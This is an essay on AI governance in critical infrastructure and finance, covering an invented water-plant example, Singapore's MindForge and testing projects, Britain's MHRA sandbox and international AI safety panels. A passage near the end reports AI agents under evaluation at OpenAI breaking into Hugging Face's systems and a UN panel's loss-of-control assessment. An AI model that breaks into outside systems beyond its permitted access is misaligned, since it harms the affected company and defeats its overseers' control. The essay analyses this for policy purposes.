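Suppose a plant pumps treated water up to a storage tank, from which it flows down to a town. A supplier offers an AI tool that forecasts the town's demand from the weather and past use. Every hour, the tool proposes pump speeds so that the plant does most of its pumping when electricity is cheap. The plant and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the agencies' advice.

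**Is AI the right tool?** The plant spends £400,000 a year on electricity for pumping. A fixed timetable that favours cheap hours would save £24,000 and cost £5,000 to run, a net gain of £19,000. The AI tool would save £48,000 and cost £23,000, including staff time, a net gain of £25,000. The difference is £6,000 a year, which one burst main could easily wipe out. A manager might reasonably choose the timetable and stop here, but this one keeps considering the AI tool because electricity prices are becoming harder to predict.

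The tool is a predictive model that only proposes settings. An operator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the existing controllers block any setting outside fixed limits on pressure and pump speed. The supplier also offers a chat assistant, built on a language model, that explains the proposals. The company can run the assistant on the office network with exported data. But it may produce a convincing but false reason for a bad setting, so operators should not relax a limit because of its explanation.

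**What data leaves the plant, and on what terms?** The tool needs tank levels, flows and pressures. The plant sends these through a one-way connection, so an intruder in the supplier's cloud service can't use it to reach the pumps. The tool shows its settings on a screen, and the operator enters them by hand. The company running the plant doesn't share network diagrams, because they would help an attacker for years. The contract requires the supplier to say where it hosts the model, to get permission before training on the plant's data, and to report any sign that the tool can give improper advice. The company also keeps the right to switch off the AI features.

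The company's staff should first test the tool on old data, including last summer's heatwave and the day a main burst. They should then connect it to a simulated plant with real controllers, and finally run it beside the operators for a month without acting on its proposals. The month alone would prove little, because if one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 49% chance that a month's 720 proposals include no unsafe ones. Staff therefore also need the data from the heatwave and the burst main to test the tool under strain.

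**Can a person step in quickly enough?** The tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the company wants at least 800 in reserve for fires and to maintain pressure. The town uses 300 an hour. If the tool wrongly proposes stopping the pumps and the operator agrees, a full tank takes 80 minutes to fall to the reserve level, so an operator who checks every half hour can correct the mistake. But if the pumps stop too abruptly, a pressure wave arrives within seconds, before any operator can react. Human oversight can't prevent that, so the pumps need a controller that always slows them gradually, whatever command it receives.

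The company adds an automatic check that flags suspicious proposals. The tool makes 8,760 proposals a year, of which about nine are unsafe. If the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, the operator sees about eight real warnings and 175 false ones a year. After a few months, most people would start clicking through the warnings without checking them. Cutting the false flags to 0.2% would make roughly one warning in three real. For this reason, the agencies ask operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of true ones. That comparison matters more than a supplier's claim that the check catches 90% of unsafe proposals.

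Under the company's rule, the plant switches off the forecasting tool and returns the pumps to the fixed timetable if actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 15% for three hours, or if the data link fails. A new housing estate could cause such forecast errors because its demand isn't in the model's training data. To keep their skills, operators also run one shift a month without the tool, and the incident plan lists who can disconnect it at night.

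In this exercise, the company had to supply every number needed to answer the agencies' questions. A large utility has engineers who can do that, but Utility Dive points out that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. For them, the guidance is more a list of topics to study than advice they can use to make decisions.

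There is little evidence so far about who has used the guidance. WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, passed it on the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). It reached the sector quickly, but that doesn't show that any company changed a contract or a controller because of it.

### Singapore's banks write a handbook

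A financial regulator can be much more specific because it deals with one sector in one country. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to improve how financial firms manage AI risks. The project began with banks and generative AI, and later expanded to include insurers, asset managers and other kinds of AI, including agents.

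The law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *MAS Project MindForge*, lists 12 banks, eight insurers and four capital market firms as members of the project's later phase, including DBS, HSBC, Prudential and BlackRock. Five industry associations also joined, as did Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

In March 2026 they finished a toolkit of three documents: a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for practitioners, and 23 pages of case studies, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*. In one case study, DBS describes how it keeps a central record of all its AI models and introduced an in-house coding assistant in stages, with human oversight and strict data controls. A smaller bank could copy these practices much more easily than it could apply a principle about governance.

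MindForge also has the clearest link to what a regulator now expects. MAS consulted on proposed guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Financial firms should have their oversight arrangements and a list of their AI uses ready by October 2027, and should meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control by October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains how the demands vary with risk. A firm that uses AI only to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings needs just a basic policy, such as a ban on entering clients' details. A firm that uses AI to help decide who gets a loan needs much stricter controls, including some against unfair bias.

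*Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) explains that the four sections of the banks' handbook follow guidelines that MAS had already proposed. MAS will also have the handbook updated to reflect its expectations. The banks probably influenced the guidelines too, since MAS had been working with many of the same firms for more than two years before proposing them.

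The arrangement is useful even if the firms changed nothing in the guidelines, because a bank learns from the regulator what it must achieve and from other banks how they did it. MAS is keeping the group together as part of a workgroup on newer risks, such as agents. It plans to consult again in 2027 on further guidance about these risks, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

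### Pairing testers with the people who use AI

The AI Verify Foundation's project produced test methods instead of rules. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA began matching specialist testing firms with organisations that used generative AI. By May they had paired 16 testers with 17 users. About half of the organisations were in Singapore, and the others came from eight places including Canada, Germany and the UK.

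The rules kept the tests close to real use. Each application had to be in service or being prepared for it. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or used the application, and test the whole application as well as the model inside it. In AI Verify Foundation's list of pairs, Softserve tested a tool that summarises medical reports for a hospital, PwC tested one that helps bank staff write to wealthy clients, and another firm tested an assistant for staff who investigate money laundering.

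The testers found it hard to choose what to test. According to the AI Verify Foundation's summary, they rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check whether public-facing tools produced offensive or harmful content. They mostly wrote test cases for the specific job because no suitable ones were available. They judged the answers with human reviewers or with another language model, which is quicker but also makes mistakes, so people have to check a sample of its judgments. The participants also advised checking the stages inside an application. If a medical summary leaves out an allergy, the hospital needs to know whether the tool failed to find the right page or found it but didn't use the information, because the two faults need different fixes.

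This is good evidence that tests of a model leave out much of what a hospital needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about how safe such applications are in general, because the organisations volunteered, there were only 17 applications, and a person checked the output in 12 of them.

Later work has drawn on the project. IMDA consulted on a starter kit for testing applications for four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to attack. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard that builds on this kit and on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the project's permanent successor. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that Singapore also planned to start accrediting testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. Cavanaugh and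 Camilleri want Britain to certify such firms too.

Applications in the successor sandbox receive no regulatory approval from IMDA or any sector regulator, according to the AI Verify Foundation, so a good result doesn't give anyone permission to use a product. A hospital could commission an excellent test and find that the health regulator wanted a different one.

### A sandbox for medical devices

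Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) avoids that problem by taking part in the testing. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it and developers try out products together to see how well the existing rules work. The rules for medical devices are designed for products that stay much the same after approval. But a tool that takes notes during appointments might only transcribe in one version and suggest a diagnosis in the next, and somebody has to decide when it needs a doctor's level of scrutiny.

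Few applicants get a place. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the pilot accepted four of 36 applications and that the second phase, which began in April 2025, accepted seven of 51. The second group included AI for clinical note-taking, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

MHRA staff helped the developers decide which regulatory problem to study, what to predict and how to test it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the developers then carried out all the tests and analysed the results. MHRA combined their findings in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, which recommends changes to regulation. The programme report warns that it isn't formal guidance, so a company can't rely on it to get a device approved. MHRA also commissioned an independent evaluation of the programme.

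In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), MHRA says it was already passing results from the pilot to a national commission on AI in healthcare. The commission, launched in September 2025, advises MHRA on a new regulatory framework, which MHRA planned to publish in 2026. The best evidence that the results were useful would be a rule in that framework that can be traced to a problem one of these products revealed.

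The government evidently thinks the method is worth continuing. Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports funding of £1.2m a year until 2029. If each year's group stayed at seven products, that would be about £170,000 per product, which is reasonable for finding out where the rules fail but far too much for checking every device on the market.

None of the three partnerships has yet shown that patients or bank customers are safer. MindForge can show that a regulator set expectations matching its handbook, and the testers in Singapore can point to a proposed standard. The Airlock has so far only sent recommendations to people who may use them. But its host, MHRA, is the only one of the three hosts that studied particular products to find out whether its own rules were wrong. The banks' handbook helps firms follow a regulator's expectations, but it would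 be a poor way to discover that those expectations were mistaken.

### The technology industry's proposal for Britain

In early December 2026, techUK proposed a similar approach for all of Britain's critical infrastructure. techUK is a trade body for technology companies, some of which sell AI or assurance to these sectors. It drew on interviews with its members, a roundtable, and a conference held with the research organisation RAND Europe.

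techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* starts from the observation that most infrastructure organisations buy AI and few build it. The purchase is therefore a good moment to ask for evidence, when the supplier still wants something from the customer. After that the customer should keep monitoring the system, because a single assessment goes out of date. techUK asks government and regulators to find out where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it. It also wants regulators to publish shared expectations across sectors, agree when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, and add AI to the existing systems for reporting incidents.

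The request for a map is the most revealing because, if techUK is right that nobody has one, a British minister who learned of a serious fault in a widely used AI product could not say which water companies depended on it.

Some other proposals need more care. techUK wants suppliers to reuse assurance evidence with many customers, which would save everyone money. At the invented water plant, the supplier could reuse a test showing that its forecasting software copes when a sensor fails. But it could not reuse evidence that the software's proposals keep one town's tank above 800 cubic metres, because another town's tank is different. A buyer with few staff may not notice which evidence doesn't apply to its own plant, and suppliers have little reason to mention it.

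techUK also argues that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should not become the means of governing AI, and that existing sector regulators should do the job. This fits the case for starting from the sector, and it would also suit companies that hope to avoid a separate AI law. The argument may well be right anyway, but it counts for less as independent support. techUK has an influential position in what happens next, since it leads the industry advisory group of the UK's AI assurance consortium, as it announced in techUK's *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. There it also admits that organisations want independent checks on AI but that the profession to provide them credibly doesn't exist yet.

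### Too general, or too close to the industry

Nine agencies writing for dams, refineries and traffic lights could hardly set a maximum error for one town's demand forecast, though critics can complain that sector guidance is too vague to follow. The agencies were also writing for companies that are free to ignore the document, because it imposes no requirements.

A general document can still be useful as a first layer. It stays valid when the next model comes out, and an engineer at a small company can cite nine agencies when she tells the directors that a chatbot should not control chlorine dosing. It lacks a second layer, in which a sector's regulator and operators supply specific numbers. Singapore's banks have a 173-page version of this. A water regulator could do something similar for perhaps the five most common uses of AI in its sector, with typical limits, test cases and contract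 terms. Small companies would gain the most, because they would no longer have to work these out alone.

More detailed guidance depends more on people from the industry, however, which leads to the other complaint, that companies are writing their own rules. The complaint has some merit. BP helped with the operational-technology guidance, as did five technology companies, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. The guidance recommends monitoring networks for unusual behaviour, and these five companies sell security products that do this. In Singapore, the cloud companies that supply AI to banks helped write the banks' handbook on managing AI risks. The developers in the Airlock tested their own products.

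Keeping the companies out would be worse, because they have the drawings, the failure records and the people who have run the equipment. A better protection is to let them write about methods while someone else decides what is good enough. MAS did this by issuing the guidelines itself after a public consultation. The AI Verify Foundation insisted on outside testers. MHRA relied on the developers' own analyses, so it has a greater need for someone to repeat a few of the tests. The Health Effects Institute's separate review committee is one model for this.

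A sceptical reader can also look for advice that goes against its contributors' interests. Following the operational-technology guidance in full would give BP more work, which is mildly reassuring. It would also bring the security companies more sales. Under the MAS guidelines, banks remain accountable for AI that they buy from others, which is expensive for the banks and convenient for the cloud companies. But bank supervisors have long treated outsourcing this way, so the rule is weak evidence that the suppliers got what they wanted.

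The small companies missing from these groups may matter more than the members. MindForge's members are mostly large firms, and a water company with two IT staff can't spare one of them for a year of drafting meetings. Even in good faith, large firms can write guidance that assumes a compliance department. Before publication, a regulator could correct some of this with little effort by asking three small companies to apply the draft to a tool they already use.

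## Scientific panels that inform without recommending

A government that distrusts Britain's testing institute, or the American companies whose models the institute tests, often can't check their claims about those models for itself. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its first report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Some scientists and diplomats therefore want a large international panel to set out the evidence and leave each government to decide how to respond.

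### Why leave out the recommendations

Suppose one government wants to license frontier models and another opposes any new regulation of AI. If a panel recommends licensing, the second government's easiest defence is to attack the science. If the panel reports only that models can now break into a common type of controller, both governments can accept the finding, because doing so commits neither to a policy. They will still disagree about licensing, but over its costs and their values rather than over whether the tests were sound.

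A panel also lets small countries share in work they could not afford alone. Rwanda can nominate one expert to read the drafts, which costs far less than running an institute with 100 technical staff. A regulator there can then cite a report on the evidence that its own government's nominee has checked.

Such a panel should therefore have high legitimacy, and the standing of its scientists gives it credibility. Its work is somewhat less salient, because a text written for dozens of governments can't address one regulator's decision. Its role is similar to that of Pielke's science arbiter, though some people want a separate group to add policy options afterwards.

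### How the International AI Safety Report comes together

World leaders asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He has ultimate responsibility for the report and leads more than 30 writers, who jointly decide its contents.

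Outside specialists review the early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report covers. The writers consider all the comments and use those they think appropriate.

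The countries' nominees give only technical feedback on the AI report, so no government can strike out a sentence it dislikes. The report's own writers control its three-page executive summary, whereas the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve its summary for policymakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that this approval has become harder as climate science has become more political. The AI report's approach is quicker and protects the science, but a minister can truthfully say that she never agreed to the report, which makes it easier to disown than a climate summary that her own delegation approved.

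The second edition covers less than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because the UN's panel covers broader concerns. A hospital concerned that a diagnostic tool works less well for some patients would need another source.

Two facts about the 2026 edition weaken the claim that distrustful governments can share it. First, nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for UK AISI, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The writers' control over the text is a reasonable answer to this, but a government that suspects the British institute will still notice. Second, the edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Many American academics helped write the report, so American science is well represented, but the government with the most direct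 power over the leading AI companies has no listed part in checking it.

### How one finding is worded

The executive summary's paragraph on jobs shows how the report separates agreement, disagreement and uncertainty. It begins with a claim the writers make jointly, that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". It then reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. It ends with the early evidence, which shows no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing.

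With these distinctions, a labour ministry can reasonably plan for many office tasks to change, but it would be unwise to base a budget on either group's employment forecast. It also knows which figures to start collecting. On cyber attacks, Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. They don't describe two opposing schools here, and the problem seems to be a lack of evidence more than disagreement about how to interpret it.

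The paragraph on jobs gives no number. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but here one reader might take it to mean 60% and another 95%, and neither would know the date by which to expect it. The hypothetical water company, with its 2% threshold, could do very little with "remains uncertain".

The second edition partly fixes this. It includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress. But these describe what AI may be able to do, and the water company would still have to work out what that means for its pumps.

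### Singapore's research priorities

The Singapore Consensus is written for the people who fund research. In May 2026 Singapore invited scientists, AI developers and government institutes to a meeting about which safety problems most need work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, unusually for a document about AI safety, of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The contributors argue that rivals can cooperate on research into managing risks because it is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't touch trade secrets.

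The contributors select priorities but don't rank them. The 2025 version had three areas of research: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. The new version adds the resilience of society, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone isn't enough. For example, the contributors want faster ways to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

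Some of the most useful judgments are about where more research isn't the main need. On AI-generated child abuse images, the contributors think the science is comparatively mature and that the obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A funder with £10m for child safety might therefore do more good by paying for work on adoption than for another detection method.

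The contributors call the consensus scientific and "not a policy document", but they also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. They don't name a law, but a legislator could easily infer what kind of law would help. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its job. A water company could apply that principle to a supplier's agent next week, while a list of research topics would be much harder to use that quickly.

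Getting so many people to agree can make the numbers vaguer. The contributors put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, a wider range than UK AISI found in its cyber tests. The difference doesn't matter to the water company that sets its budget each April if the announcement comes in January, because even a 12-month lag would end before the following year's budget. A company choosing between July and October for the same work would need UK AISI's narrower range.

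### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

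The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers far more than Bengio's other one, including schools, farming, human rights and children's safety. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Members had to reach a broad consensus on the report as a whole, but none has to endorse every point. Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This caution protects the panel from accusations of alarmism, but it may also delay early warnings that only a few specialists understand.

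The report went to all 193 member states before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching so much agreement so quickly and for giving the dialogue a template to build on. It saw the panel's job as recording where scientists agree and differ. This response is modest evidence that governments on opposite sides of the AI race can use the same document.

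A panel can avoid naming a policy and still have little control over whether people think it recommended one. Secretary-General António Guterres was less restrained than the panel, telling governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The National wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate more and invest in expertise. The panel's wording is softer, but it does say that closing the gaps it found requires sustained investment in countries' ability to evaluate and use AI.

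In June, before the report came out, Tony Oweke had raised a different worry for the Council on Foreign Relations, about who could influence the panel. Oweke had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. UN members settled on a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should make its rules. Oweke also points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. Because the panel works by broad consensus, those four may not need a majority to affect its conclusions.

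The membership of these panels also overlaps a good deal. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN's panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Two of the UN panel's other members are senior advisers to the safety report. When the three documents agree, a minister should therefore give that agreement less weight than if the panels were independent.

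### A proposal to form a consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that this still leaves a gap. He distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the first *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available and thinks it should remain a synthesis. A synthesis can report existing agreement, but to form a new consensus, someone has to bring disagreeing scientists together for long enough to find out whether they can agree.

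The IPCC's working groups meet repeatedly and argue until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting. When they can't agree, the authors state the uncertainty in standard terms or describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to try something similar on a small scale. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so it could draw on far more of the field than any appointed panel.

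The conference also depends heavily on AI industry funding, and many attendees work in the industry. Bommasani believes NeurIPS could handle this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, since a statement about which risks are real could hurt a company far more than a rejected paper would. He wrote before the UN created its panel, and added in a footnote that its role was unclear and might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN. The panel has since produced the kind of agreed text he had in mind, though only among its 40 members.

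### How much evidence should come first?

Even with a perfect account of the evidence, governments would have to judge when there is enough of it to act. Both the safety report and the UN's report describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen before they act.

Bommasani and other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a statement hosted at Stanford University, that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. A major law aimed at a poorly understood risk can do more harm than good, and it is hard to repeal once companies and officials have adapted to it. While that evidence is lacking, the signatories wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI in use.

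Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They also value evidence, but warn that requiring too high a standard of it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and companies control much of the information about their own systems. They also cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence, and list 15 goals, including incident reporting, independent risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

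To see where the disagreement lies, suppose a water regulator is considering a rule that would cost companies £10m a year in total. If a certain AI risk is real, it will cause £40m of damage a year, all of which the rule would prevent. If it isn't real, the rule achieves nothing. On average, the rule saves more than it costs if the risk has more than a 25% chance of being real.

If the risk has a 20% chance of being real, the regulator should not impose the rule yet. But suppose a duty to report incidents, costing £0.5m, would show within a year whether the risk is real. If it is, the rule would save a net £30m a year, so at 20% the duty is worth about £6m for each later year, and both sides would presumably support it. At 40%, they might disagree about the rule. A regulator who acts only on risks that are more likely than not to be real would refuse it, although it would save £6m a year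 on average. The case for refusing is stronger if the rule would be hard to undo, because companies might then keep paying £10m a year even if the risk turned out not to be real.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want governments to collect evidence and developers to disclose more. The Stanford-hosted statement calls for strong evidence only before *highly committal* policy, and most of the 15 goals commit a government to fairly little. The two sides still disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is poor, and how far to trust people who ask for more time. No panel can settle that by reading more papers. Bommasani and Stephen Casper are both members of the writing group for the 2026 safety report, which suggests that people who disagree about policy can work together on a report that makes no recommendations.

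### Is a consensus too slow?

The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. AI changes too quickly for a report on that schedule to be useful, and even a year is a long time. The UN's panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The 2026 safety report uses evidence published before December 2025. If that doubling rate continued, the systems could complete tasks 2.4 to 4.8 times as long by September 2026.

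The report's team publishes shorter updates between editions. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the team explained that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The first update came out on 15 October 2025 and reassessed only the risks on which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had substantial new evidence to add. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced another on 25 November, about managing risks and technical safeguards. The updates help, but the first one arrived nine months after the original report.

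The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes thematic briefs for the same reason, and its first was a harder test. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. According to the panel, the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

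In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they define loss of control differently. In the February report, the term meant a situation in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, whereas people did stop the agents. The panel's broader definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Even so, an official who had read only the February summary would have been badly prepared for what happened in July.

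About two months is a short time for 40 scientists on several continents to produce a brief. Because of this speed, the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version. Members also had to explain it during an excited public debate. At the launch, Bengio said people should separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

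Whether two months or a year is too slow depends on the decision. A hospital that has to decide tonight whether to disconnect an AI agent can't wait for either. Rules take much longer. Singapore's financial regulator issued its AI guidelines 11 months after proposing them and gave firms until October 2028 to meet all of them. A regulator on that timetable could read two editions of the safety report before its deadline, so slowness is a much weaker objection to panels that advise on rules than to panels that advise on emergencies.

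### Has a regulator changed its mind?

The panels' diplomatic uses are the easiest to document. The UN's preliminary report gave the Geneva meeting a common starting point. On the day of the first brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The presidents and ministers behind it must have prepared it beforehand, so the brief was probably more an occasion for the declaration than a reason for it. The IPCC offers some hope of larger effects, since Bommasani links its reports closely to the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements, but those are treaties between governments.

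There is much less evidence for sector regulators. In their forewords to the 2026 safety report, Bengio and the British and Indian ministers all say it should help policymakers, but none names a decision that the first edition changed. A regulator would provide convincing evidence if it published its reasons for a rule, cited a finding from one of these reports, and said what it had planned to do before reading it. Such influence may be hard to recognise even where it exists, because a water regulator who reads the safety report, for example, has probably also seen UK AISI's own test results and may not remember which of them persuaded her.

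## Independent groups that draft options and supply experts

A minister who has read a summary of the evidence still needs someone to draft the options she can choose from. Scientific panels mostly decline to do this, so some people want independent intermediaries to do it, such as think tanks, forecasting groups, university policy centres and charities that help specialists move into government.

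### What an outsider can do that an official can't

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, describes the typical reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. That official doesn't have time to work through a long evaluation report, let alone call its authors to ask which test conditions mattered.

Researchers may have the time but rarely know government procedure. They might propose a requirement that a water regulator has no power to impose, or send the proposal a week after the department has fixed its budget. A former official would quickly spot either mistake.

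Outsiders can also start before anyone in government is interested. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, points out how quickly political interest changes. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the US vice president said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. She suggests drafting regulation during quiet periods so that it is ready if an incident revives interest. A charity can do this if its donors agree, whereas an official would struggle to justify spending six months on a law that the minister had ruled out.

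Outsiders can also work out what a test result means in practice. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises an attempt to do this for biological attacks by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the London-based group. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100bn. On those figures, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the added risk would be worth up to $10bn a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all of them were very unsure. The $100bn figure is too uncertain for a finance ministry to take literally,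 but the ministry can at least dispute it, which is hard to do with a model's score on a biology test.

### The Swift Centre's competition

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched an open competition for advice in a form that officials could use. It supplied five forecasts about AI, on subjects including the abilities of AI agents, effects on jobs, and autonomous weapons. Entrants chose a forecast and wrote to a particular political leader, using a four-page template like those officials use. They had to set out the main options and recommend one. The centre received 29 submissions and put them online with the forecasts. The judges had experience of energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the United States.

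The organiser thinks policy is essentially about predicting what is likely to happen and how much an intervention would change that. He argues that policy papers rarely state either prediction, so writers and readers can easily misunderstand each other.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a region's hospitals next year at 20%, and the damage at £50m. The health minister could spend £3m on offline backups, which would cut the chance to 12%, or £9m on new systems, which would cut it to 4%. On average, the backups would prevent £4m of damage, £1m more than they cost. The new systems would prevent £8m, £1m less than they cost. But if the original chance were 40%, and each option still removed the same proportion of it, the new systems would have a net gain of £7m and the backups £5m. If a memo recommended the backups without giving the 20% estimate, the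 minister couldn't see how much the recommendation depended on that estimate.

The organiser singled out four entries, on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, a state capability for AI-enabled hacking, and deaths from disease outbreaks linked to language models. Judging by their titles, all four are for national leaders, and none would help a bank supervisor or a water regulator much. But the template would probably suit a regulator's board just as well as a minister.

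The Swift Centre promised to help the people who wrote the best entries reach decision-makers. The write-up doesn't report that any entry changed a decision, and the centre doesn't seem to have published later results. The number of entries shows that people will write such memos, and the grades show what experienced judges thought of them, but neither shows that a minister read one. The centre also wanted to give people new to AI governance practice at writing professional advice, which the competition could do even if nobody acted on the memos.

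### Eight stages of a government decision

The organiser bases his criticism of other AI safety work on an account of how central governments decide things:

1. *Identification.* Someone notices a problem.
2. *Oxygen.* Researchers, campaigners or companies draw attention to it with long reports, press releases and round tables.
3. *Monitoring.* Officials begin to follow it and discuss whether to take it further.
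4. *Escalation.* Officials write to senior leaders about it.
5. *Steer.* The leaders tell officials to ignore it, keep watching or come back with options.
6. *Advice.* Officials write down specific options and a recommendation.
7. *Decision.* The leader chooses.
8. *Implementation.* Officials draft a law, build a business case or start a consultation.

He claims that most AI safety work stops at the first two stages. This is plausible, though he offers no count to support it. In his experience, going straight to the sixth or eighth stage, with the advice or even the legislation already written, works very well. Whenever one group hands an idea to the next, someone can misunderstand it or give it a low priority. An understaffed department dealing with a crisis may also welcome finished work.

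The stages he skips, however, normally establish that a leader wants options before officials write their advice. Without them, a draft reaches someone who hasn't asked for it. The organiser accepts that earlier work has to create the conditions, and that somebody has to get the draft in front of a decision-maker. He also thinks that think tanks often owe their influence more to their closeness to power than to the quality of their reports. His example is Britain's Centre for Policy Studies, which he says is far more influential when its friends in the Conservative party are in government. If he is right, an excellent memo by someone without such friends may go unread, and a writing competition addresses only the smaller part of the problem.

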